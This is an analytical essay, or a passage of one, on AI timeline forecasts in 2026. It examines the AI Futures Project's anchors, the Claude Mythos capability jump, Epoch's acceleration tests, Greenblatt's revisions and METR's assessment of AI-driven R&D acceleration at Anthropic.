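The evidence for the doubling time of uplift minus one is weaker. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date, so the group recalculated using the date when Anthropic's long-term capability trend would have predicted such a model, and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

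The two surveys are hard to compare. The 1.25x figure is a median for people chosen from among the heaviest Claude Code users, and the 4x figure is an average from what METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll. Heavy users probably gain more from AI than others, so the difference in who was surveyed may have hidden some of the growth, while the change from a median to an average may have exaggerated it.

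Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that exaggeration by employees doesn't affect the doubling time much unless it has been getting worse. This is true if employees overstate uplift minus one by a constant factor. If the real gain was a third of the reported gain in both surveys, uplift went from 1.08x to 2x, and uplift minus one doubled as many times as it did in the reported figures. But if employees overstated their total output by a fifth both times, the real figures are about 1.04x and 3.33x, and the doubling time falls from two months to 1.2. When uplift is close to 1x, a small error in the estimate has a large effect on the apparent growth rate.

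METR's survey suggests slower growth. Respondents thought AI had increased the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, a doubling time of about seven months. They forecast 2.5x for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. Under Kokotajlo's 20x requirement, counting from March 2026, AC would arrive in August 2028 at the first rate and in mid-2033 at the second, so the same survey and formula can support either forecast. Neither date deserves much confidence, because respondents were recalling and predicting their own productivity, and over a third were academics or doctoral students.

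### How the group weighs the anchors

Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model combines the resulting probability distributions. Uplift gets the most weight, 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast according to the reader who quoted the website. The group's reasons are that it has a clearer idea of how much uplift AC requires than of the required revenue or time horizon, and that it expects uplift minus one to stay closer to an exponential as effective compute grows. Time horizons are easier to measure, and they are a more direct test of coding ability than revenue is.

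These are good reasons to prefer uplift if a forecaster knows its current value, but uplift is the most important input and currently has the worst data. METR can estimate today's time horizon fairly well, but nobody knows how long a time horizon would be needed to automate coding. Giving half the weight to uplift and dividing the rest between the other two anchors seems sensible, though the exact weights made little difference to Kokotajlo's median because his three anchors gave nearly the same date.

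### Whether agreement between the anchors is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

The anchors are only partly independent. Each gives an estimate of the effective compute AC requires, but the same projections of computing power and software progress turn all three estimates into dates. If those projections are too fast, all three dates will be too early and will still agree. Suppose the error in each date has one component with a standard deviation of 12 months from the anchor's own inputs and another of 12 months from the shared projections. The combined standard deviation for one date is then about 17 months. Averaging the three dates would reduce it to about 10 months if the errors were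 fully independent, but reduces it only to about 14 because the projections are shared.

Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three anchors. He and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. No data constrain the revenue threshold, so forecasters have particular freedom in choosing it. Someone who already expects AC around the end of 2027 may find a threshold more plausible if it gives that date than if it gives 2030.

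Very close agreement between the dates can be a warning sign. If the inputs produced independent errors of 12 months, three dates would all fall within three months of one another only about 2% of the time. The inputs may have been more accurate than that, as Kokotajlo's interpretation requires, or they may have come from a shared belief about when AC will arrive. Fast revenue growth may also have pushed the dates together, which would be less troubling. With revenue growing 6x a year, every threshold from $400 billion to $1.3 trillion gives a date between August 2027 and April 2028, so a forecaster could be far wrong about the threshold and still get a date close to the others.

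The disagreement between forecasters is more informative. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's final medians for AC were more than two years apart, and their co-author Brendan Halstead's was in between, at January 2029. They used the same three anchors and the same model, so the methods alone don't determine the date to within two years. Some of the difference comes from adjustments outside the model. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages, as he had in December. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's.

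In a better test, different people would set the inputs for each anchor without seeing one another's answers, though this still wouldn't detect an error in the shared projections. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November was one that Lifland and colleagues had thought very unlikely under any of their model's forecasts, even though the three anchors had agreed less than three months earlier.

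### Why record revenue changed so little

The AI Futures Project said in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter. Since its April update, Kokotajlo's AC median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about half a year. Seven months is not that small compared with the wait Kokotajlo expected, which was a little over two years in April and 15 months in August. Only about four and a half months of that drop came from the passage of time.

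Surprise at the revenue figures can explain little of this. The group fitted its curve to revenue that was already growing about tenfold a year while the ECI rose 15 points, so the curve implied record revenue. The group then assumed slower growth. This was also its first revenue-based forecast, so it had no earlier one for the new figures to exceed.

Even a real surprise would have had a limited effect. If revenue were twice what a forecaster expected at the present ECI, with growth of 6x a year and a fixed threshold, the date from the revenue anchor would move 4.6 months earlier. If that anchor has a quarter of the weight and the others don't change, the combined median would move roughly one month earlier. Extra sales without extra capability would also justify raising the threshold, which would cancel most of that shift.

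The group also fixed an approximation that had become misleading. Its model had treated all current progress as the work of people, although AI had started to contribute noticeably. The model therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was already growing, and so how much effective compute each recent gain in capability had required. This error would have made the predicted date of AC too early, so correcting it moved the date later and offset some of the evidence for an earlier one.

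## Coding agents and Claude Mythos in spring 2026: acceleration or a single jump

Much of the evidence behind the August 2026 forecasts arrived between December and April. Programmers began handing whole projects to coding agents over the winter, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 followed in February, and in April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. After three strong models in under five months, many people in the industry felt that progress had sped up. Forecasters had to decide whether AI had started to improve faster or one very good model had arrived early.

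### Why coding agents spread so suddenly

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin points out that nobody had made visible progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. He attributes the change to models becoming less likely to get any one step of a task wrong, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

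Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. Halving the error rate twice makes a nearly useless agent worth using, even if errors have been falling at the same rate for years. The ECI had stayed on the trend it had followed since late 2024, so a forecaster who was already extrapolating that trend had little reason to revise their timelines when programmers started using agents.

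People who had expected agents to fail until someone invented a new kind of AI had reason to revise their timelines, because existing methods had turned out to be enough. Wiblin was surprised too, and thought very useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed.

### How far above trend was Mythos?

The case for an acceleration rests more on Mythos than on the spread of agents. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reviewed benchmarks, revenue, researcher productivity and compute prices in spring 2026. He considered an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest possible signal of acceleration. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but outside estimates on Epoch's scale put it roughly on trend.

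Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, and he gave it more weight because those skills matter most for AI that helps to build AI. But a commenter pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores to allow comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. Both results can therefore be right, because Mythos was far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models but much closer to the trend for the whole industry. Todd noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI, so it may have caught up. A forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone should change less when a lagging company catches up than when the leader pulls further ahead.

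The size of the acceleration also depends on where one starts measuring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, quotes two estimates from Anthropic. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the trend breaks at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it breaks at Opus 4.6. The second estimate covers two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gives about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos, a rate of 48 points a year over those two months. Adding a month for a full release, as Todd suggested, lowers the rate to 32.

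### An early release and a faster trend

At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, a gain of eight points takes about six months, so the trend predicted a model as good as Mythos in early August. Mythos arrived four months earlier. How much this should change a forecast depends on why it came early.

Todd considered four explanations and thought two were the most plausible. Mythos could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep increasing compute at that rate, so a very large training run brings future progress forward without adding to it.

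His third explanation was that AI had learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length. In that case the acceleration should continue. One commenter had become more doubtful about this, because getting good at tasks that last several weeks does not make a junior developer ready to plan and guide a huge project. The fourth explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

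The table shows what three possible continuations would do to two invented milestones, at scores of 185 and 217 on Anthropic's index.

| After Mythos | Score of 185 | Score of 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress falls back to the old line | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| The old rate continues from Mythos's level | October 2027 | October 2029 |
| The rate stays at 28.8 points a year | February 2027 | March 2028 |

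If Anthropic only did a large training run earlier than it otherwise would have, neither date moves. If progress made a single jump and the gain lasts, both dates move about four months earlier. If the rate of progress has increased lastingly, the nearer date moves a year earlier and the later one moves two years earlier.

Nobody could tell in April which of these would happen. A forecaster who gave them chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, in the order of the table, would move their median for the nearer milestone by only four months, to October 2027. But they would now give a 25% chance of reaching it by the end of February 2027, which they had previously thought almost impossible. Someone could believe that Mythos was probably a single jump, barely move their median, and still have good reason to prepare for a much earlier date.

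Forecasting AI Futures did something similar but went further. The author thought the jump was likely an outlier, yet tentatively gave even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028. Part of this forecast has little to do with Mythos, because the author already believed that time horizons were doubling every three months, while Kokotajlo used four.

Results from the next models supported a single jump. Opus 4.7 was on the old trend, but Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos, so Mythos had little time to help with its development. The successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months later, was a better test because Anthropic's staff had used Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin reported that progress over those two months had returned to its earlier rate. He concluded that Mythos's size had brought its capabilities forward by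 about three months, and that similar jumps would follow every year or two as companies obtained enough chips for a new largest-ever model.

If each such jump gains three months and one comes every 18 months, AI makes 21 months of progress in 18, which is 17% faster than the trend between jumps. That is worth including in a forecast but is far from a doubling. Wiblin warned that two data points two months apart couldn't settle the matter. METR's November estimate, based on more models, was close to the lower of Anthropic's two figures.

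### Epoch's test for acceleration

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a more careful test of whether AI progress had sped up. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, added one more observation, and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also dropped individual results, or blocks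 of them, to check whether the best-performing curve changed.

On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch got the same result when it ran the test on daily values of the best score to date, a check that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

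WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

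This is good evidence of an acceleration in 2024 but little evidence about spring 2026, because neither Epoch nor METR had yet scored Mythos. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already shortened their doubling times to reflect the faster trend, so shortening them again because Epoch confirmed it would have counted the same acceleration twice.

The study also can't show whether progress is still accelerating, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. Six months is too short to separate them. If the ECI rises at a steady 15 points a year, it gains 7.5 points in six months. If the rate starts at 15 points a year and grows by 30% a year, it gains 8. The difference matters to forecasters looking three years ahead, when the gains would be 45 and 68 points.

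### Revenue, productivity and compute prices

Todd called revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's did. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of roughly $1 billion and OpenAI roughly $5.5 billion. If Anthropic's grew tenfold each year and OpenAI's 3.5-fold, their combined revenue would grow 4.5x in the first year, 5.7x in the second and 7.4x in the third.

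Todd wanted to know whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it had no more market share to take, or would slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's own growth did jump in the first quarter, so the changing mix doesn't explain everything, but Todd doubted there was enough compute to sustain that growth. The slowdown that autumn was consistent with his caution.

Researcher productivity was the most direct test of whether AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic asked 18 researchers whether Mythos could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Nobody had said this of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers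 were producing eight times as many lines of code as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Todd preferred an estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Even the 4x productivity figure from Anthropic's staff survey would, by Anthropic's estimate, less than double the pace of progress. Neither speedup would explain six months of progress in two months. Researchers also had only weaker models to help them develop Mythos. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it withheld the details outsiders would need to check this.

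The last piece of evidence is the rising price of compute. By Todd's estimate, an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do the work of an office employee who costs $50 an hour, companies would be willing to pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, and by July Wiblin put the rise since December at 50%.

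Higher prices show that demand for compute was growing faster than supply, but the cause could be millions of people adopting existing coding agents rather than better models. Higher prices also speed up future progress by encouraging investors to build data centres, but in the meantime they slow it by making experiments more expensive.

Todd concluded that an acceleration led by Anthropic might have begun, but that it was too early to tell. He thought existing trends would lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration would lead to it in one to two. If the events of spring 2026 raised a forecaster's probability of acceleration from 10% to 25%, the average wait would fall from 3.3 years to 3.0, using the midpoints of Todd's ranges. A forecaster who is unsure whether progress has accelerated can therefore still revise the forecast, but in this example by only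 about four months.

Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year. In January, fully automated AI research in 2027 would have shocked him, and it only began to seem plausible to him in 2029 or 2030. By July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. His reasons included useful agents, revenue, the productivity gains that Anthropic reported, and the jump with Mythos. The first three are largely the same development, so they shouldn't count as separate surprises. He had also corrected an earlier mistake about the cost of running AI, which is a good reason to revise his timeline but isn't evidence of an acceleration in 2026. As a point against shorter timelines, he noted that AI was still bad at messy work. An AI-run café in Stockholm had started with $18,000 and was down to $2,000 after two months.

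### Greenblatt's forecast before the surge

In November 2025, before most of this happened, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote down what he expected and examined Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. To make the forecast testable, he took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all remote work in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would be wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

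Anthropic had never given a probability for its forecast, and its wording varied between "we expect" and "could emerge", so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. In his post for Redwood Research, he put his own probability at 6%. If METR's trend held, the 50% time horizon would be about 16 hours at the end of 2026, far short of what automating research engineering would require. He also expected the last few missing skills to take a while, and doubted that speeding up engineers would speed up AI progress enough. Engineers working ten times as fast might make overall progress only about 70% faster.

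Greenblatt then worked out what intermediate progress to expect if Anthropic was right. He compressed the later part of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On that path, AI would speed up research engineers by 1.8x in March 2026, almost 3x in June and 5x in September. His own forecast was about 1.75x at the end of 2026.

He also said in advance that if June matched the path, he would put about 20% on fully automated AI research before May 2027 and move his median for it to around mid-2029. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he said he would shorten his timelines, but not by how much.

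By his own estimates, the second case happened. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the speed-up for research engineers at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x by April. After the Mythos announcement, his guess was 1.75x, a level he had not expected for another eight months and very close to the path he had thought so unlikely. But that path then required almost 3x by June. His private estimate for all research staff, which the AI Futures Project used in August, had risen only from 1.55x in April to 1.7x, far too little to stay on the path.

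By then, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also seemed to expect a later date. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that he made this prediction in May, for the end of 2028. Someone who still put 50% on powerful AI by early 2027 would normally give a much higher figure for a date almost two years later, especially since automating AI research is only part of what powerful AI has to do.

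### Twenty times instead of four

Greenblatt made his main revision before the Mythos announcement, mostly in February. He raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. That change in odds implies a likelihood ratio of a little over two.

Greenblatt was most surprised by AI's performance on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but he now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. Opus 4.6's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours, so a factor of four gives just over one working week and a factor of 20 gives six working weeks.

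He had tried this himself, using software he wrote to coordinate several AI agents on two programming projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They can do this because they write their own tests and keep revising the program until it passes, so they can usually recover from a bad decision. On a difficult AI research task, where good ideas mattered more, they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress.

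Redwood Research published his reasons for thinking that this brought full automation nearer. He hadn't expected AI to manage such work yet, so AI in general was probably more capable than he had thought. Progress on these tasks also seemed to have become superexponential earlier than he expected. And AI that good at programming might speed up AI research.

The 20x is limited evidence of what AI can do. Most AI research is not easy and cheap to check, because experiments are expensive and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. Greenblatt thought time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's test. He found that AI had poor judgement in many areas, and that its judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. He also broadly agreed with a reader who suggested that these huge projects are partly long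 sequences of small ones, which a large team could finish even if each person stayed only a few days. If so, the 20x partly reflects how easily such projects break into pieces, and it is weaker evidence that AI could handle a project that can't be divided this way.

Doubling the odds seems reasonable given both the surprise and these limits. His medians remained fairly late, at early 2031 for the point when a leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to 2020's AI. He also admitted that his numbers were unstable and that he had moved them somewhat later again in the week before publishing.

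### Further along, or useful sooner

Greenblatt returned to the subject in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after Anthropic reported the 4x productivity gain from its staff survey. He didn't believe AI was as valuable as having every employee work four times as fast. If he did, he would shorten his median estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

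Greenblatt's rough formula for how a speed-up of staff affects AI progress, with the amount of compute for experiments unchanged, is:

*speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓*

The exponent is below one because faster staff still share the same chips. The final third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. A 4x speed-up gives about 1.75x faster progress, and Greenblatt's own estimate of a 1.55x speed-up gives about 1.2x. He was unsure of the exponent, and with values from 0.3 to 0.7, a 4x speed-up gives between 1.3x and 2.1x. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up of roughly 40x, but by Greenblatt's formula it would take about 5.3x. If he is right, the same survey result is much more alarming.

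Yet he said that faster progress would account for little of his revision. If the 4x figure were true, he would conclude that AI is useful at a lower level of capability than he thought, which makes progress faster from now on, and that AI is more capable than he thought, which means less progress remains. The second conclusion was the main reason he would revise his timelines.

The simple uplift model from August, with Kokotajlo's requirement of 20x for an Automated Coder, gives a rough estimate of how much a later starting point and faster progress each shorten the timeline. To go from 1.55x to 20x, the uplift above 1x must double 5.1 times. If that takes four years, each doubling takes 9.4 months. Starting from 4x leaves only 2.7 doublings, or 25 months. If progress also runs at 1.75x instead of 1.2x, the remaining time falls to 17 months, close to Greenblatt's 1.3 years. The later starting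 point therefore saves 23 months, and faster progress saves another 8.

If Anthropic had instead found ways to get a 4x speed-up from a model no more capable than Greenblatt already believed, only the faster progress would shorten his timeline, from four years to about 33 months. That may still be too short, because his four years already assumed that AI would speed up research as it improved. The same survey result could therefore justify a wait of 17 months or nearly three years, depending on whether the model was more capable than he had believed.

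He drew the same distinction in his revision. He now thought progress would be faster in 2026 than in 2025, though he had previously expected it to be slower, because AI had turned out to be more useful for research and he expected companies to train with much more compute. But he warned against double counting, since his timelines had always assumed that progress would speed up as AI came closer to automating research.

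Greenblatt thought that a careful survey of Anthropic's staff could resolve much of this disagreement, provided that respondents understood exactly what kind of speed-up they were estimating. Preferably, an outside organisation would run it. He would shorten his timelines substantially if the survey found a speed-up much higher than his 1.55x, and he guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it was much lower than they expected.

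## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the revisions of November 2026

Greenblatt had wanted an outside organisation to find out how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR investigated a broader version of that question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to the company's internal data. It released the public version of its findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier by a year or more, and it named METR's work as the biggest single reason.

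### What METR saw and what it could publish

For its assessment of Anthropic, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, records of algorithmic improvements, staff surveys, counts of code written, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It also interviewed about fifteen key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

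In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

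The main measurement that still stands is that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, at about 29 points a year, up from about 15. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR also recalculated the ratio under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the result look more certain than it is.

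METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its overall judgement. Most of the staff who worked on the project came to believe Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagreed somewhat.

Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. There were three such models, and their training runs ended between July and October. Outsiders can run their own benchmarks on Anthropic's public models, but they have to take the scores of these three on trust.

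Outsiders have even less evidence about the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. METR then guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that too. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument by elimination: a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Only someone with Anthropic's records can check that no second breakthrough or new supply of data kept it going.

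The public evidence about AI's role is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In interviews, employees told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, and that there were some signs it would soon contribute more on its own.

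METR also listed reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. If a normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, 29 points would be 1.6 times normal. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

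### From 1.9x to 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, because that is what their model predicts. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, progress is 0.9 above it, and METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI:

*AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7*

Splitting the increase multiplicatively instead gives nearly the same result, since 1.9 to the power of 0.8 is also about 1.7. The inputs affect the result far more. The table combines several of METR's ratios with the 80% guess, except in one row, which uses 50%. The last column uses Greenblatt's rough formula for how much faster staff would have to work to produce the acceleration.

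| Growth compared with earlier rate | AI's share of the increase | AI-attributable acceleration | Staff speed-up required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest of METR's recalculations) | 80% | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 1.5x (bottom of the 95% interval) | 80% | 1.40x | 2.4x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x | 2.6x |
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.8x (top of the 95% interval) | 80% | 2.44x | 8.1x |

A 1.7x acceleration of AI progress requires much more than the 1.7x gain in productivity that Greenblatt estimated for research staff in the summer. By his formula, that gain makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Staff would have to work nearly four times as fast to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

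In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why the gap is so large. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Like Greenblatt, she assumes that faster researchers improve algorithms but don't add training compute. If algorithms used to supply half to two-thirds of growth, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total growth rate. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to research, output grows with the square root of labour, so speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5x requires speeding up labour about 6x, and 3x requires 9x.

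Cotra then adjusts for the easy improvements running out sooner when research goes faster, which means the staff speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. She therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about ten times as fast, and she finds it striking that this is close to the 12x in the Slack polls. However, Greenblatt's formula turns a 12x speed-up into about 2.9x faster progress, well above what METR measured, so the agreement is weaker than it looks and, on his assumptions, the employees exaggerated by a lot.

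### Why the August model had given this less than 4%

Kokotajlo's forecast, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7x or greater acceleration in November below 4%, and his August inputs show roughly why. They included a coding uplift of 2x, with the part above 1x doubling every five months, which gives an uplift of about 2.5x by mid-November. Even if all research staff had gained as much as programmers, Greenblatt's formula would give an acceleration of only 1.4x. The group's model is more complicated, but its runs could reach 1.7x by November only if several inputs were far from their medians.

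In August, the group had found that events as a whole were running behind *AI 2027*. But Lifland and colleagues now calculated from the 1.7x figure that AI's contribution to AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Newman had wanted to give this part of the scenario the most weight.

### New dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher

The group published a quick response on 10 November, warning that its modelling might contain errors. It focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) rather than the Automated Coder. A SAR also needs the judgement to choose good experiments. The group tried several simple extrapolations and a version of its existing model.

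| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
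| Speed-up reported by employees | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste extrapolation assumes that progress never accelerates beyond its recent pace. It still gives 2027, because doubling the rate of progress halves the remaining time. Its two dates depend on whether the group allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software without more chips.

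The employees' reports give the latest date. The group extended them as a plain exponential, which it thought might be too cautious, but it also suspected that the reports were too high. Benjamin Todd separately extrapolated Anthropic's automation data. According to Mowshowitz, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

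These dates are no more independent of one another than the three anchors in August were. Every row that uses recent data relies on figures from Anthropic, and two of those rows use the same employees' reports in at least one version.

The AI Futures Project normally runs its model many times, with a new set of inputs each time, and uses the spread of results as its forecast. For the filtered model, it left the inputs as they were but kept only the runs in which the acceleration attributable to AI matched METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027, three months away. In these runs, AI usually matched the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and it went on to speed up research further.

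The group then added a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. This made the dates later, because an earlier speed-up means that the acceleration has grown more slowly since. If the acceleration went from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, the part above 1x doubled every 3.3 months. If it had started at 1.1x, that part would have doubled every 2.1 months. After another six months, the first trend would reach about 3.5x and the second about 5.9x. The two dates from uplift per ECI point differ for the same reason. The date is July 2027 if AI contributed nothing a year ago, and December if the employees' reports of an earlier contribution are correct.

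The final forecasts are later than the filtered model's February median. All the authors now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The authors now give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a chance of between 35% and 65% of arriving before 2028.

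### How much of the revision comes from a faster rate

Kokotajlo's old median for SAR was about 26 months away. If the measured acceleration is accurate and progress goes 1.9 times as fast as he assumed, those 26 months shrink to roughly 13 or 14, which puts SAR at the end of 2027. The faster rate alone could therefore account for most of his revision.

A 1.9-fold speedup alone could not explain Lifland's revision. If his old median was the middle of 2030, SAR was 44 months away, and dividing by 1.9 gives 23 months, or October 2028. To put SAR in 2027, he must also believe that less progress remains than he had thought or that the rate will keep rising. Either belief is reasonable if AI is already doing a large part of the research, but the AECI graph alone doesn't support either one. These calculations are rough. They could make SAR too early, because both men's old forecasts already included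 some acceleration, or too late, because a faster start leads to more acceleration later.

To explain why the August model failed, the authors considered different input values and changes to the model's structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations concerned coding by AI that is just short of an Automated Coder.

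The answer affects the date, as it did with the 4x figure from Anthropic's staff survey. If AI speeds up research more than the group believed but is no more capable than it believed, someone with Lifland's old forecast should expect SAR in 2028 rather than 2027, unless the rate rises further.

### One estimate and a filtered model

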